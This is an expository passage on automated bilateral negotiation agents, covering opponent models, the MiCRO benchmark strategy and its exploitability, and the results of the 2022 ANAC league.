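The estimate ranks all six possible deals in the seller's true order of preference, including the close pair in the middle, with the high price and fast delivery at 0.86 and the middle price and slow delivery at 0.80. The buyer can therefore tell that the seller would rather give way on delivery than on price. The correlation between estimated and true utilities is 0.96, although the estimates are off by 0.17 on average. To evaluate a model of an opponent's full preferences, Baarslag and colleagues recommend measures based on correlation or ranking, because an agent choosing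 between offers rarely needs the exact utilities.

According to Tunalı and colleagues, HardHeaded's model assumes that the opponent keeps its demands within a range that moves steadily downwards, tries different offers instead of repeating the same ones, and holds firm on the issues it values most.

### Weighing candidate preferences

A Bayesian model starts with a list of preference profiles the opponent might have and assigns each a probability. It also needs an assumption about how the opponent concedes. When an offer arrives, the model calculates its value to the opponent under each profile and compares that value with what the opponent should be demanding at that moment under the assumption. Profiles that fit well become more probable.

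For the same seller, take just two candidates. One has weights of 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery, and the other has them the other way round. To keep the example short, the buyer already knows how the seller scores the values within each issue. It expects the seller's demands to fall in a straight line from 1 to 0.4, and it updates the probability of each profile $h$ as follows:

$$P(h \mid \omega_1,\dots,\omega_k) \propto P(h)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u_h(\omega_i)-d_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

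Here $u_h(\omega_i)$ is the utility of offer $i$ under profile $h$, $d_i$ is the expected demand, and $\sigma$, set to 0.2, controls how much deviation the model allows.

| Offer | Expected demand | Utility if price matters most | Utility if delivery matters most | Probability that price matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, slow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| High, slow | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
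| High, fast | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 88% |
| Middle, slow | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Middle, fast | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 98% |

Most of the information about the seller's preferences comes from the third offer. If the seller cared mainly about delivery, the value of its offers to itself would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.30 in one step, which doesn't fit a gradual concession.

The best-known model of this kind in automated negotiation, by Hindriks and Tykhonov, combines every possible ranking of the issues with several simple shapes for the scores within each issue. It also keeps probabilities for a set of concession schedules. With ten issues and three shapes, there are $10! \times 3^{10}$ profiles, or about 200 billion, so Hindriks and Tykhonov also proposed a faster version that learns the weights and the scores separately. Several ANAC agents adopted it.

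### The same offers in a different order

Both models use the order of the offers as evidence about the opponent's preferences. Suppose the same seller, with the same preferences, makes the same five offers in this order: middle price and slow delivery, high and slow, high and slow again, middle and fast, high and fast.

The price now changes three times and the delivery only once, so the frequency model's weights reverse, to 0.42 on price and 0.58 on delivery. The Bayesian model's probability that price matters most falls from 98% to 32%. This model expects the seller to open with an offer worth 1.00 to itself. An opening offer of the middle price with slow delivery is worth 0.85 to a seller that cares most about delivery but only 0.65 to one that cares most about price, so it is evidence that delivery matters more. A buyer using either model would overestimate what fast delivery costs the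 seller, and might agree to pay too much for it.

The seller may not be trying to mislead the buyer. According to Tunalı and colleagues, many strong agents concede over the session as a whole but pick individual offers partly at random. Late in a session, an agent may also concede on an important issue while using several minor ones to keep its total utility up. A seller could also choose this order to mislead the buyer, and the 2026 league later scored agents on misleading each other. This would be risky, because the buyer can accept any offer the seller makes, and the fourth is worth only 0.35 to the seller.

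Repetition causes a different error. If the seller makes the five offers in their original order and then repeats the last one ten times, the frequency model counts the middle price 12 times and the high price three times. The high price's score drops to 0.25, and the model ranks the deal the seller conceded to as the seller's favourite. The weights also drift back together, to 0.51 and 0.49, because every repetition adds the same amount to both. Tunalı and colleagues found this drift in experiments. With enough repetition, every issue's weight converges to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of issues. Some agents repeat offers to avoid revealing their preferences.

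Their alternative compares blocks of offers instead of consecutive pairs. It raises an issue's weight only if that issue's mix of values has stayed about the same from one block to the next while another issue has moved in what looks like a concession. A block of identical offers therefore does not change the weights. The increases also shrink over time, since late offers are weaker evidence of which issues matter. To limit the damage to the scores, the model adds 1 to each count and raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.25, the high price in the example would score 0.74 instead of 0.25, which is still less than the middle price. In their experiments, the new model estimated both weights and scores more accurately than the classic one. It still depends on detecting concessions, and it uses its own estimate of the opponent's scores to do so.

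### Why simple counting did better

The Bayesian model looks stronger in the two-issue example, but it only had to compare two candidates, and its assumption about how the seller would concede was roughly correct. Real agents have to compare more candidates without knowing even roughly how the opponent will concede.

Researchers can test an opponent model by comparing its estimates with the opponent's true preferences, or by putting it into an agent and seeing whether the agent's results improve. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues took the second approach in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, testing a selection of leading models that learn during a session. Renting reports that frequency models performed better than Bayesian ones in Baarslag and colleagues' comparisons of the models used in ANAC.

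Tunalı and colleagues suggest two reasons. Frequency models tend to assume less about how the opponent behaves, so fewer of their assumptions can be wrong. They are also quick to compute, so when the deadline is in seconds, an agent using one can exchange more offers and explore more of the possible deals. This speed would matter much less if the rules limited the number of offers instead of the time.

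Baarslag and colleagues warn that a good model can look poor when tested against opponents that don't satisfy its assumptions. They recommend measuring both accuracy and negotiating results, using several bidding strategies and a balanced set of scenarios. In their survey, they could not name a best method for any of the four quantities because most researchers had tested their own model in their own setting.

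### Choosing a strategy to suit the opponent

An agent can also use what it learns to change its whole strategy. In *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining*, Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2022) extended their automatically configured agent to choose among several strategies. They first found the settings with the highest average utility on a training set of opponents and scenarios. They then searched for further settings, counting only improvements on what the agent could already achieve by choosing among its existing strategies, which favoured new strategies that did well where the existing ones did badly.

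A trained selector picked one strategy for each negotiation. It used features of the scenario, such as the number of possible deals, and four measures of the opponent's past behaviour: how long it took to agree, how far it conceded at most and on average, and how well the agent's default strategy did against it. The agent used the default strategy in its first two meetings with each opponent to collect these measures.

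In a tournament against 16 agents that were not in the training set, the version with three strategies averaged 0.788. The default strategy alone averaged 0.742, so the improvement was 6.2%. A selector that always made the best choice among the three would have reached 0.832, which means the real one captured about half of the available gain. The runner-up, MetaAgent, averaged 0.752. (The paper puts the winning margin at 5.6%, but that figure matches the third-placed agent's 0.746. The margin over MetaAgent was 4.8%.)

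The 6.2% gain is measured against the default, which was the best single strategy on the training set. On the test set, another of the three did better by itself, scoring 0.754. The gain over that strategy would be about 4.5%, although nobody could have known beforehand to pick it. The selector also used information about the scenario, so knowledge of the opponent accounts for only part of the gain. Renting and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot check whether an opponent is exploiting it. An opponent that knew the method could use the first two meetings to steer the selector toward a softer strategy later.

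### How ChargingBoul classifies opponents

Few entrants in the main league have tried to learn an opponent's strategy in addition to its preferences. *ChargingBoul* describes an agent that did, and that agent came second in 2022. After each session, it calculates two numbers from the offers it received and uses them the next time it meets the same opponent.

To calculate the unique bid index, ChargingBoul splits the list of the opponent's offers in half and counts the distinct offers in each half. If the second half has more, it adds 1 to the index and repeats the procedure on that half. It calculates the average utility index the same way, but compares how much the offers in each half were worth to ChargingBoul. It classifies an opponent with a unique bid index of 5 or more as a Boulware agent. It classifies any other opponent as a Hardliner if its average utility index is 2 or less, and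 as a Conceder if that index is higher.

| Opponent's offers | Unique bid index | Average utility index | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same offer 64 times | 0 | 0 | Hardliner |
| The same offer 62 times, then two new ones | 5 | not needed | Boulware |
| A new and slightly better offer every time | 0 | 6 | Conceder |

By default, ChargingBoul follows a Boulware curve that ends at 0.5. Against a Conceder, it lowers the end point to 0.4 to make a deal more likely. Against a Boulware agent, it sets its own $\beta$ to $0.2 \times 2^{5-\text{ubi}}$, where ubi is the unique bid index, so that it concedes about as late as the opponent did. An index of 5 gives a $\beta$ of 0.2, and each further point halves it. In the last $0.5^{\text{ubi}}$ of the session (about the final 3% for an index of 5), ChargingBoul also lowers its minimum to 0.3. It then proposes the best offer it has received, if that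 offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by its estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. It does not make this concession to a Hardliner.

ChargingBoul is also hard to model because it picks each offer at random from a range around its target utility, and the range widens as the session goes on. This kind of randomness misleads frequency models, yet ChargingBoul uses one to estimate its opponents' preferences.

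The classification could be fooled, because the unique bid index counts new offers whether or not they are concessions. A hardliner could vary a trivial issue in its last two offers, be classified as a Boulware agent, and become eligible for the late concession at the next meeting. ChargingBoul's only remaining protection would be the limit of 0.6 on the opponent's utility, which it has to estimate.

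Agents that remember past sessions can learn something useful from a negotiation even if it ends without a deal. In *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining*, Buron, Ductor and Guessoum (2018) consider agents that start price negotiations mainly to study the other side and then walk away. They propose that a trusted third party first check whether the two sides' reservation prices allow a deal, that the rules limit the number of offers, and that the sale go ahead even if the talks fail. If they do fail, the buyer pays the highest price it declared, the seller receives the lowest price it declared, and the community keeps the difference. A buyer that exaggerates what it would pay in order to meet more sellers therefore risks having to pay that price. They leave open how to stop a buyer from declaring too low a price.

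## MiCRO, a strategy that needs no model of its opponent

Work on opponent models assumes that an agent bargains better if it has information about its opponent. De Jonge (2022) tested that assumption in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* by running leading ANAC agents against a very simple agent that learns nothing about its opponent. He named it MiCRO, for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers. It has no settings to tune, and its offers don't depend on how much time is left.

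### The rules

Before the negotiation starts, MiCRO sorts every possible deal from best to worst for its own user into a list $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_K$. At each turn it compares $m$, the number of different offers it has made, with $n$, the number of different offers it has received. If $m \le n$, it proposes the next deal on its list, $\omega_{m+1}$, unless that deal is worth less than its reservation value, $rv$. In all other cases, it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random.

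MiCRO accepts an offer $\omega$ if

$$u(\omega) \ge \max\{u(\omega_{\text{low}}),\, rv\}, \qquad \omega_{\text{low}} = \begin{cases}\omega_{m+1} & \text{if } m \le n\\ \omega_m & \text{if } m > n\end{cases}$$

In other words, it accepts anything at least as good as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose.

The strategy resembles tit-for-tat, but it does not need to measure the size of the opponent's concessions. MiCRO treats every new offer as a concession, even one that is worse for MiCRO than the offer before, because the opponent may still have given something up to make it. In return, MiCRO always makes the smallest concession it can, moving one place down its list.

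Suppose agents X and Y can make five deals, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

| Deal | Utility to X | Utility to Y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| E | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If both agents use MiCRO and X starts, the negotiation takes five turns.

| Turn | Proposal | Worth to the agent receiving it | Least that agent would accept |
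|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X proposes A | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Y proposes E | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | X proposes B | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | Y proposes D | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | X proposes C | 0.6 | 0.6, so Y accepts |

They agree on C, which is also the Nash bargaining solution.

Now suppose Y is a hardliner that proposes E every time. X proposes A and then B. It has then made two different offers but received only one, so it repeats A and B until the deadline, and there is no deal. X loses nothing, since E was worth 0 to it. In the Nice or Die scenario, where a hardliner's favourite deal is worth 0.16 to the other side, MiCRO's user would lose that 0.16 by refusing in the same way.

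The refusal does protect MiCRO against an opponent that simply waits. In the machine example, a patient buyer exploited both the Boulware seller and the Conceder. A MiCRO seller would propose the high price with slow delivery, then the high price with fast delivery, and then stop conceding. The buyer would do better to accept the second offer, worth 0.60 to it, than to hold out and get its fallback of 0.30.

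### Results against leading ANAC agents

De Jonge ran four small tournaments, each between MiCRO and the top three or four agents from one year of ANAC. Sessions lasted up to 180 seconds, and each pair of agents negotiated at least three times in every domain. The table gives average utilities, first including and then excluding sessions between an agent and a copy of itself.

| Rivals from | Domains | MiCRO | Best rival | MiCRO against its copy | Agents that are the best reply to themselves |
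|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 9 | 0.689 / 0.663 | AgentLG, 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.790 | MiCRO |
| 2013 | 18 | 0.68 / 0.66 | MetaAgent, 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.745 | MiCRO |
| 2018 | 18 | 0.667 / 0.641 | Beta One, 0.654 / 0.636 | 0.745 | MiCRO and Beta One |
| 2019 | 12 | 0.75 / 0.75 | AgentGG, 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.753 | MiCRO |

MiCRO against MiCRO was an empirical equilibrium in every test. In the 2018 test, Beta One against Beta One was also an empirical equilibrium, but each side scored only 0.708. CUHKAgent, the winner of the 2012 competition, averaged 0.508 against MiCRO, while MiCRO averaged 0.611 in the same sessions. MiCRO also outperformed two standard Boulware agents.

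De Jonge's claim that MiCRO "clearly outperforms" these agents is a little strong given the averages. When sessions between copies of the same agent are excluded, MiCRO tied for first place against the 2012 and 2019 agents and led by 0.02 or less against the others. Much of its advantage comes from sessions between two MiCRO agents, where it scored higher in all four tests than any other agent did against its own copy. The 2018 and 2019 agents were also built for different tasks, with three parties or incomplete preferences, though this does not apply to the 2012 and 2013 agents. Still, a tie is enough for de Jonge's argument, because the competing agents had opponent models and MiCRO had none.

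The small, strong fields probably helped MiCRO. In *MiCRO Agent 2022*, a two-page description that accompanied the agent's entry in that year's league, de Jonge predicts that it will do especially well against strong agents but may score poorly in a mixed field, because other agents will gain more from the weak ones than MiCRO will. It finished mid-table in that league, but Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that it came second of 15 in 2023.

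### Where MiCRO stops conceding

An adaptive agent needs a floor to stop a hardliner from taking everything, but the best floor depends on the opponent's private utility function. De Jonge showed theoretically that MiCRO has a floor without calculating one.

To find it, imagine two MiCRO agents lowering their demands in step. Let $\Omega_1^{(i)}$ be the deals worth at least as much to agent 1 as the $i$-th deal on its list, and $\Omega_2^{(i)}$ the same for agent 2. These sets grow as $i$ increases, and at some point they overlap:

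$$b = \min\{\,i : \Omega_1^{(i)} \cap \Omega_2^{(i)} \neq \emptyset\,\}$$

The deals in this first overlap form the balance set, and an agent's balance value is the lowest utility it could get from them. For X and Y, no deal is in the top two of both lists, but C is in the top three of both, so both balance values are 0.6.

The result also needs a definition of sensible behaviour by the opponent. De Jonge calls an agent consistent if it never does any of the following:

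- propose a deal after rejecting one that was at least as good for itself, unless it has since proposed that one too;
- accept a deal after rejecting a better one, with the same exception;
- reject an offer at least as good for itself as something it has already proposed.

His example of inconsistency is a seller who asks for $100, hears an offer of $75, and then drops the price to $50.

Against a consistent opponent, MiCRO never settles below its balance value, as the five deals show. X will settle for D only after Y has made three different offers, and by then X has already proposed C. Y prefers only D and E to C, so at least one of its three offers must be C or something worse for itself. If Y made that offer before X proposed C, a consistent Y would have accepted C. If Y made it afterwards, Y rejected C and then asked for something no better, which is also inconsistent unless the offer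 was C itself, and X would have accepted that.

De Jonge also proves that the floor is no higher than this. If the balance values exceed the reservation values, for at least one of the two sides some strategy can force MiCRO down to its balance value.

This would be a poor guarantee if balance values were low. De Jonge compared them with the utilities at the Nash bargaining solution in the 35 domains of ANAC 2012 and 2013, setting reservation values to 0. In 29 domains, both sides' balance values were within 0.1 of their utilities at the Nash solution, and in 20 of those they were within 0.05. He calls this surprising and sees no obvious reason for it, but he relates it to how the two sides rank the deals. If a deal on the Pareto frontier has the same rank on both sides' lists, as C does in third place, its utilities are exactly the balance values. The ANAC domains tended to have this kind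 of symmetry around the Nash solution.

Adding just two deals to the example breaks it. One is worth 0.95 to X and 0.05 to Y, and the other is worth 0.9 to X and 0.1 to Y. C is still the Nash solution and still third on Y's list, but it is now fifth on X's. Two MiCRO agents would each work down to their fourth-best deal and agree on B, which gives X 0.8 and Y 0.2. Y's guarantee still holds, but it guarantees only 0.2. The outcome changes because X now has more good deals to go through, and Y makes a real concession in exchange for each of them.

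### What an inconsistent opponent can do

De Jonge argues that most agents can be expected to behave consistently most of the time, and in a short description of MiCRO he writes that it "can hardly be exploited". But an opponent that knows the rules has a reason to behave inconsistently, because MiCRO counts every new offer as a concession whether or not the opponent means it. The original example with five deals can illustrate this if Y now bluffs.

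| Turn | Proposal | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X proposes A | Y refuses |
| 2 | Y proposes C | X still demands 0.8 and refuses |
| 3 | X proposes B | Y refuses |
| 4 | Y proposes E | X demands 0.6 and refuses |
| 5 | X proposes C | Y refuses the deal it proposed itself |
| 6 | Y proposes D | X now accepts 0.3 |

Y gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and X gets half of what it would get under the Nash solution. MiCRO is therefore exploitable here, by the earlier definition. Y risks little by bluffing, because if X had accepted C at turn 2, Y would have got the usual outcome.

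In larger domains, the opponent would need more of these insincere offers, and it would need an opponent model to know which ones MiCRO would refuse. MiCRO is easier to model than most agents because it makes new offers in the exact order of its user's preferences.

De Jonge's experiments could not have exposed this weakness, because all the rivals were older than MiCRO and so were not written to exploit it. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues leave tests against colluding agents, and against agents that manipulate the pace of offers, to future work.

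### Were the classic domains too easy?

De Jonge used MiCRO mainly to test the domains. ANAC had moved on to harder tasks, but researchers still used the domains from its first few editions as their default benchmark. If an agent with no opponent model does as well in those domains as the best agents that have one, a good score there is weak evidence that a model helps. He concluded that the domains were too simple, that researchers should review any claim about opponent models that rested on them alone, and that new strategies should be tested on something harder, such as the enormous domains of 2014 or the game of Diplomacy. Researchers who still use the old domains should at least include MiCRO in the comparison.

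He says he still considers opponent models essential to automated negotiation. He intended MiCRO as a benchmark, not for practical applications or for bargaining with people.

An opponent model adds so little here partly because agents can make thousands of offers with almost no penalty. Two MiCRO agents can work through their lists of possible deals until they reach one both accept, and Renting notes that this deal is guaranteed to be on the Pareto frontier. If the agents were limited to ten offers, a good guess about the opponent's priorities would help much more.

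Renting also checked whether newer domains avoid the problem. The organisers of the 2022 league generated their domains at random, while those from 2012 and 2013 were handmade. He gave each domain a balance score, which is the highest total utility the two sides could reach minus the total two MiCRO agents would reach, so a score of 0 means that MiCRO finds the best total. About 80% of the older domains scored 0.05 or less, compared with 62% of the random ones, and about a third of the random ones scored exactly 0. The random domains are less balanced, but many still suit MiCRO, and Renting does not settle why.

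He expected MiCRO in particular to do better in balanced domains. In fact all the agents did, though the effect was modest.

| 2022 domains grouped by | Average utility in the easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance score | 0.689 | 0.652 | 0.611 |
| Opposition | 0.814 | 0.647 | 0.471 |

Opposition measures how far the most equal deal on the Pareto frontier falls short of giving both sides everything they want. It affected the scores much more than balance did. The agents' ranking also hardly changed between balanced and unbalanced domains. This is weak evidence against the hope that unbalanced domains alone would separate sophisticated agents from simple ones, although few of the random domains may have been unbalanced enough to test it properly.

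De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, interpret de Jonge's result as evidence that the utility functions in the old domains were too simple. Each negotiation in their own freight-market test is also simple, but they made the test harder by varying the number of rivals competing for the same customers.

### Three parties

With more than one opponent, MiCRO needs a new rule for when to concede, because the opponents may have made different numbers of offers. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered comparing MiCRO's own count with the highest (MiCRO-Max), lowest (MiCRO-Min) or average (MiCRO-Mean) of the opponents' counts.

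MiCRO-Max is easy to exploit. If two MiCRO-Max agents negotiate with a hardliner, each new offer from one prompts a new offer from the other. They keep conceding to each other while the hardliner concedes nothing, and may eventually propose a deal that is excellent for the hardliner and poor for both of them.

The researchers say something similar can happen with MiCRO-Mean. It takes a particular mix of opponents, since two MiCRO-Mean agents facing a pure hardliner would stop after two offers each. But if one opponent has made a single offer and the other has made 99, the average is 50, and a MiCRO-Mean agent would move on to the 51st deal on its list. Two colluding opponents could arrange this, with one making new offers while the other sticks to its single offer.

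The researchers chose MiCRO-Min because it concedes only when every opponent has made at least as many new offers as it has, but they then found that three such agents could get stuck. Suppose the first agent is ahead in its count of new offers and repeats an old one. The second is behind and ready to make a new offer, but it prefers the repeated offer and accepts it. The third rejects that offer and, being ahead as well, repeats an old one of its own. No count has changed, so the same thing can happen in the next round. The researchers fixed this by counting an acceptance of a new deal as a proposal, since both commit the agent to that deal.

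They tested this version against the ANAC winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018 in ten scenarios from the 2015 competition, using every combination of three agents, including those with more than one copy of the same agent.

| Agent | Average utility | Agreement rate | Average utility per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 92.6% | 0.875 |
| AgreeableAgent2018 (winner, 2018) | 0.805 | 98.3% | 0.817 |
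| PonPoko (winner, 2017) | 0.796 | 89.6% | 0.881 |
| Atlas3 (winner, 2015) | 0.758 | 99.0% | 0.765 |

The researchers caution that MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may not be statistically significant. They found two equilibria in which all three parties use the same agent, one with MiCRO, where each party averages 0.837, and one with PonPoko, where each averages 0.746. The PonPoko equilibrium is uncertain, because a party that switched to MiCRO would lose only 0.0025, less than the standard error of any agent's overall average.

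MiCRO does badly in two matchups in the same data. Against two copies of AgreeableAgent2018, PonPoko averaged 0.918 and MiCRO only 0.861, which fits de Jonge's remark that MiCRO takes less from softer opponents. The experiment's lowest scores came when two MiCRO agents negotiated with one PonPoko, with the MiCRO agents averaging 0.631 and PonPoko 0.615. Under MiCRO-Min, any one party can stop everyone's concessions, and a tough third party can leave all three worse off.

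### What the guarantee requires

MiCRO has to list the possible deals and work through them one by one, which it can't do if the price can be any real number, because there is then no next-best offer. It handled the largest domain in de Jonge's tests, with 390,625 deals, where two copies always agreed within 80 seconds, but it could never sort the $10^{30}$ deals of a 2014 domain. Even a short list can be too long if the parties exchange few offers. In de Avila-Armenta and colleagues' freight market, each side had six turns, and the prices a carrier could ask covered a range of $120 to $450, depending on the route. A carrier using MiCRO with prices in whole dollars would have lowered its price by only $5 before time ran out.

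MiCRO's user also has to rank every possible deal. The user doesn't have to specify how much better one deal is than the next, so there is no need to assign weights and scores. But the ranking has to include the option of walking away. In the 2019 experiment, de Jonge gave the agents only rankings, and he had to set the reservation values to 0 because MiCRO could not otherwise have identified which deals were worse than no deal.

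Finally, MiCRO has to recognise a repeated offer. This is trivial when offers are lists of values that a program can compare, but harder when people write them in sentences. An agent that counted "middle price, fast delivery" and "ship it quickly and we'll pay the middle price" as two different offers would concede to a hardliner that had only reworded its demand.

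## The 2022 league, where the winner was not the most stable choice

MiCRO first entered the competition in 2022, when the main league tested learning from one negotiation to the next, which MiCRO does not do. *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2023) gives calendar scheduling and energy trading as cases where the same parties negotiate repeatedly. An agent that remembers past negotiations could learn how a particular opponent behaves and adjust to it.

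The organisers had first tried this in 2021. Every pair of agents negotiated over the same 50 scenarios, so an agent could have recorded what it learned about a scenario against one opponent and used it against the next. To prevent this, the Automated Negotiation League (2021) let agents save data during a session but use it only in a separate learning step later. Renting, one of the organisers, thinks this separation made the competition too complicated. The competition drew eight agents, and only two learned between sessions.

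The Automated Negotiation League (2022) had simpler rules. Each agent could save anything in its own folder, and the organisers prevented cheating by generating a new random scenario for every meeting. A scenario had four to ten issues and roughly 200 to 10,000 possible deals. Sessions lasted up to 60 seconds, and both sides scored zero if they failed to agree. Each of the 19 agents met every other agent 50 times and was given its opponent's name. The organisers then erased the agents' memories and repeated the tournament with the two sides' preferences swapped. They ran the whole procedure five times, for 85,500 sessions in total. They gave prizes for individual utility and for social welfare, the sum of both sides' utilities.

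Eleven of the 19 agents learned between sessions, in different ways. DreamTeam109Agent decided separately for each opponent what share of its best deals it would accept, and raised that share after sessions that went badly. It also tracked how fast the opponent replied, and accepted the current offer if there was probably no time for another. SuperAgent recorded how good an opponent's offers had been at each stage of a session and demanded at least that much at the same stage next time. Tjaronchery10Agent tried to force its opponents to give in by conceding nothing in the first few sessions, and softened only if that had not worked after three.

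*LuckyAgent2022* (Ebrahimnezhad and Nassiri-Mofakham, 2022) describes an agent that chose the settings of its concession curve for each opponent by treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler working out which of several slot machines pays best. It also had a rule for when to stop learning, so that a few results would not influence its choice too much. *Meta-Strategy for Multi-Time Negotiation* (Kawata and Fujita) uses the same idea to choose between whole strategies when the same negotiation repeats many times.

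### The official result and the rerun

DreamTeam109Agent won the official competition by 0.001. It also won the prize for social welfare, which surprised the organisers because agents that maximise their own utility usually lower the total utility. LuckyAgent2022 came last. A bug in its learning mechanism limited it to agreements in 34% of its sessions.

The designers of LuckyAgent2022 fixed its bug, and Renting and colleagues reran the whole tournament with five times as many sessions. ChargingBoul won the rerun, and LuckyAgent2022 came second.

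| Agent | Learns between sessions | Official utility (place) | Rerun utility (place) | Agreement rate in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam109Agent | yes | 0.725 (1) | 0.721 (3) | 94.5% |
| ChargingBoul | yes | 0.724 (2) | 0.739 (1) | 89.1% |
| SuperAgent | yes | 0.704 (3) | 0.721 (4) | 81.2% |
| RGAgent | no | 0.682 (5) | 0.707 (5) | 88.6% |
| Agent007 | no | 0.642 (7) | 0.660 (8) | 99.0% |
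| MiCRO | no | 0.627 (10) | 0.640 (10) | 70.9% |
| LuckyAgent2022 | yes | 0.301 (19) | 0.724 (2) | 81.4% |

The repair may not explain the whole change. DreamTeam109Agent, ChargingBoul, SuperAgent and MiCRO each made about a quarter fewer offers per session in the rerun, and the speed of the computer can affect the scores when the deadline is set in seconds. The official gap between first and second place was too small to mean much. The analyses below all use the rerun or further runs with the repaired agent.

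### What memory was worth

The top four agents in the rerun all learned between sessions. The 11 learning agents averaged 0.666 and the other eight averaged 0.623. Renting concludes that the learning agents clearly did better.

To test whether memory was the reason, Renting and colleagues ran the tournament again and emptied every agent's folder after each session.

| Learning agent | Place without memory | Place with memory |
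|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 1 |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 4 | 2 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 17 | 3 |
| SuperAgent | 2 | 4 |
| CompromisingAgent | 6 | 6 |
| LearningAgent | 18 | 7 |
| AgentFO2 | 5 | 9 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 9 | 11 |
| PinarAgent | 13 | 12 |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | 19 | 17 |
| SmartAgent | 8 | 19 |

Five of the 11 agents ranked higher with memory than without it, four ranked lower, and two kept the same rank. ChargingBoul and SuperAgent took the first two places without memory, so learning alone can't explain their success in the main tournament.

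The test also penalizes agents designed to rely on memory. Tjaronchery10Agent, for example, starts as a hardliner, and without memory it treats every encounter as if it were the first. Renting accepts that a large drop may show an agent's dependence on memory as well as the value of memory, and suggests that future competitions also score agents on single encounters. An agent's rank also depends on its opponents. MiCRO uses no memory, yet it placed 14th in the tournament without memory and tenth in the one with it, because its opponents had changed.

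Fifty meetings may have been too few for the ranking to settle. In a run of 1,000 rounds, the agents' scores changed noticeably until about round 400 and slightly after that. AgentFO2, which used its records to classify opponents and set its minimum demand, got worse as the rounds went on.

### Two equilibria

For the payoff table, Renting and colleagues also had each agent negotiate with a copy of itself. Here are the results for five of the 19 agents, where each row again shows that agent's own utility.

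| | ChargingBoul | DreamTeam109Agent | SuperAgent | MiCRO | ProcrastinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.809 | 0.705 | 0.684 | 0.764 | 0.490 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.797 | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.623 | 0.435 |
| SuperAgent | 0.816 | 0.802 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.547 |
| MiCRO | 0.822 | 0.865 | 0.657 | 0.820 | 0.104 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 0.683 | 0.916 | 0.688 | 0.085 | 0.377 |

MiCRO, SuperAgent and LuckyAgent2022 (0.813) all earned more against ChargingBoul than a second ChargingBoul did, but only MiCRO's advantage is clearly larger than the measurement error.

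Of the 19 agents, only MiCRO and SuperAgent are best replies to themselves. Two MiCRO agents get 0.820 each and two SuperAgents get 0.767 each, so both sides would prefer the MiCRO equilibrium. Renting and colleagues also found 21 equilibria in which people choose at random between agents, but all of them are worse for both sides than either of these two. In the best of the 21, each side picks SuperAgent 66% of the time and MiCRO 34%, and gets 0.712. Between these two agents, MiCRO is therefore the better choice only if more than about 34% of counterparts use it.

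People would not necessarily arrive at the better equilibrium. Suppose everyone uses the same agent and repeatedly switches to the best reply to it. If they started with DreamTeam109Agent, they would move to SmartAgent, RGAgent, CompromisingAgent, ProcrastinAgent and finally SuperAgent, where they would stay. If they started with ChargingBoul, they would move to MiCRO. Of the 19 starting points, 14 lead to SuperAgent and five to MiCRO, though a few steps depend on very small differences.

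### How the official winner could be exploited

The payoff table also indicates how exploitable each agent is by a counterpart that picks the best reply to it.

| Agent | Average in the rerun | Against its own copy | Best reply to it | Its utility against that reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.739 | 0.809 | MiCRO | 0.764 |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 0.724 | 0.671 | DreamTeam109Agent | 0.828 |
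| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.721 | 0.743 | SmartAgent | 0.445 |
| SuperAgent | 0.721 | 0.767 | SuperAgent | 0.767 |
| LearningAgent | 0.675 | 0.620 | DreamTeam109Agent | 0.885 |
| MiCRO | 0.640 | 0.820 | MiCRO | 0.820 |

DreamTeam109Agent does far worse than the others here. SmartAgent finished last in the rerun, but it earned 0.921 against DreamTeam109Agent, which earned only 0.445. ProcrastinAgent, Tjaronchery10Agent and LearningAgent also earned between 0.88 and 0.92 against it. DreamTeam109Agent's way of learning probably contributed to this. After a series of bad sessions with an opponent that refuses to concede, it accepts worse deals from that opponent. This flexibility presumably also helped it climb from 17th place to third, since a poor deal still scores more than no deal. Remembering past sessions can therefore raise an agent's average score while making the agent easier to exploit.

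LearningAgent has the highest figure in the last column because the best reply to a stubborn agent is to give in, as in the Hawk–Dove game. It reached agreement in only 74% of its sessions. Its stubbornness protects its user only if the counterpart recognizes it and adapts. When two LearningAgents met, they got 0.620 each.

### MiCRO outscored every opponent and came tenth

MiCRO earned more utility than its opponent in all 18 of its pairings, although in a few the difference was within measurement error. It still came tenth, because the tournament scored agents on their own utility, not on whether they did better than their opponents.

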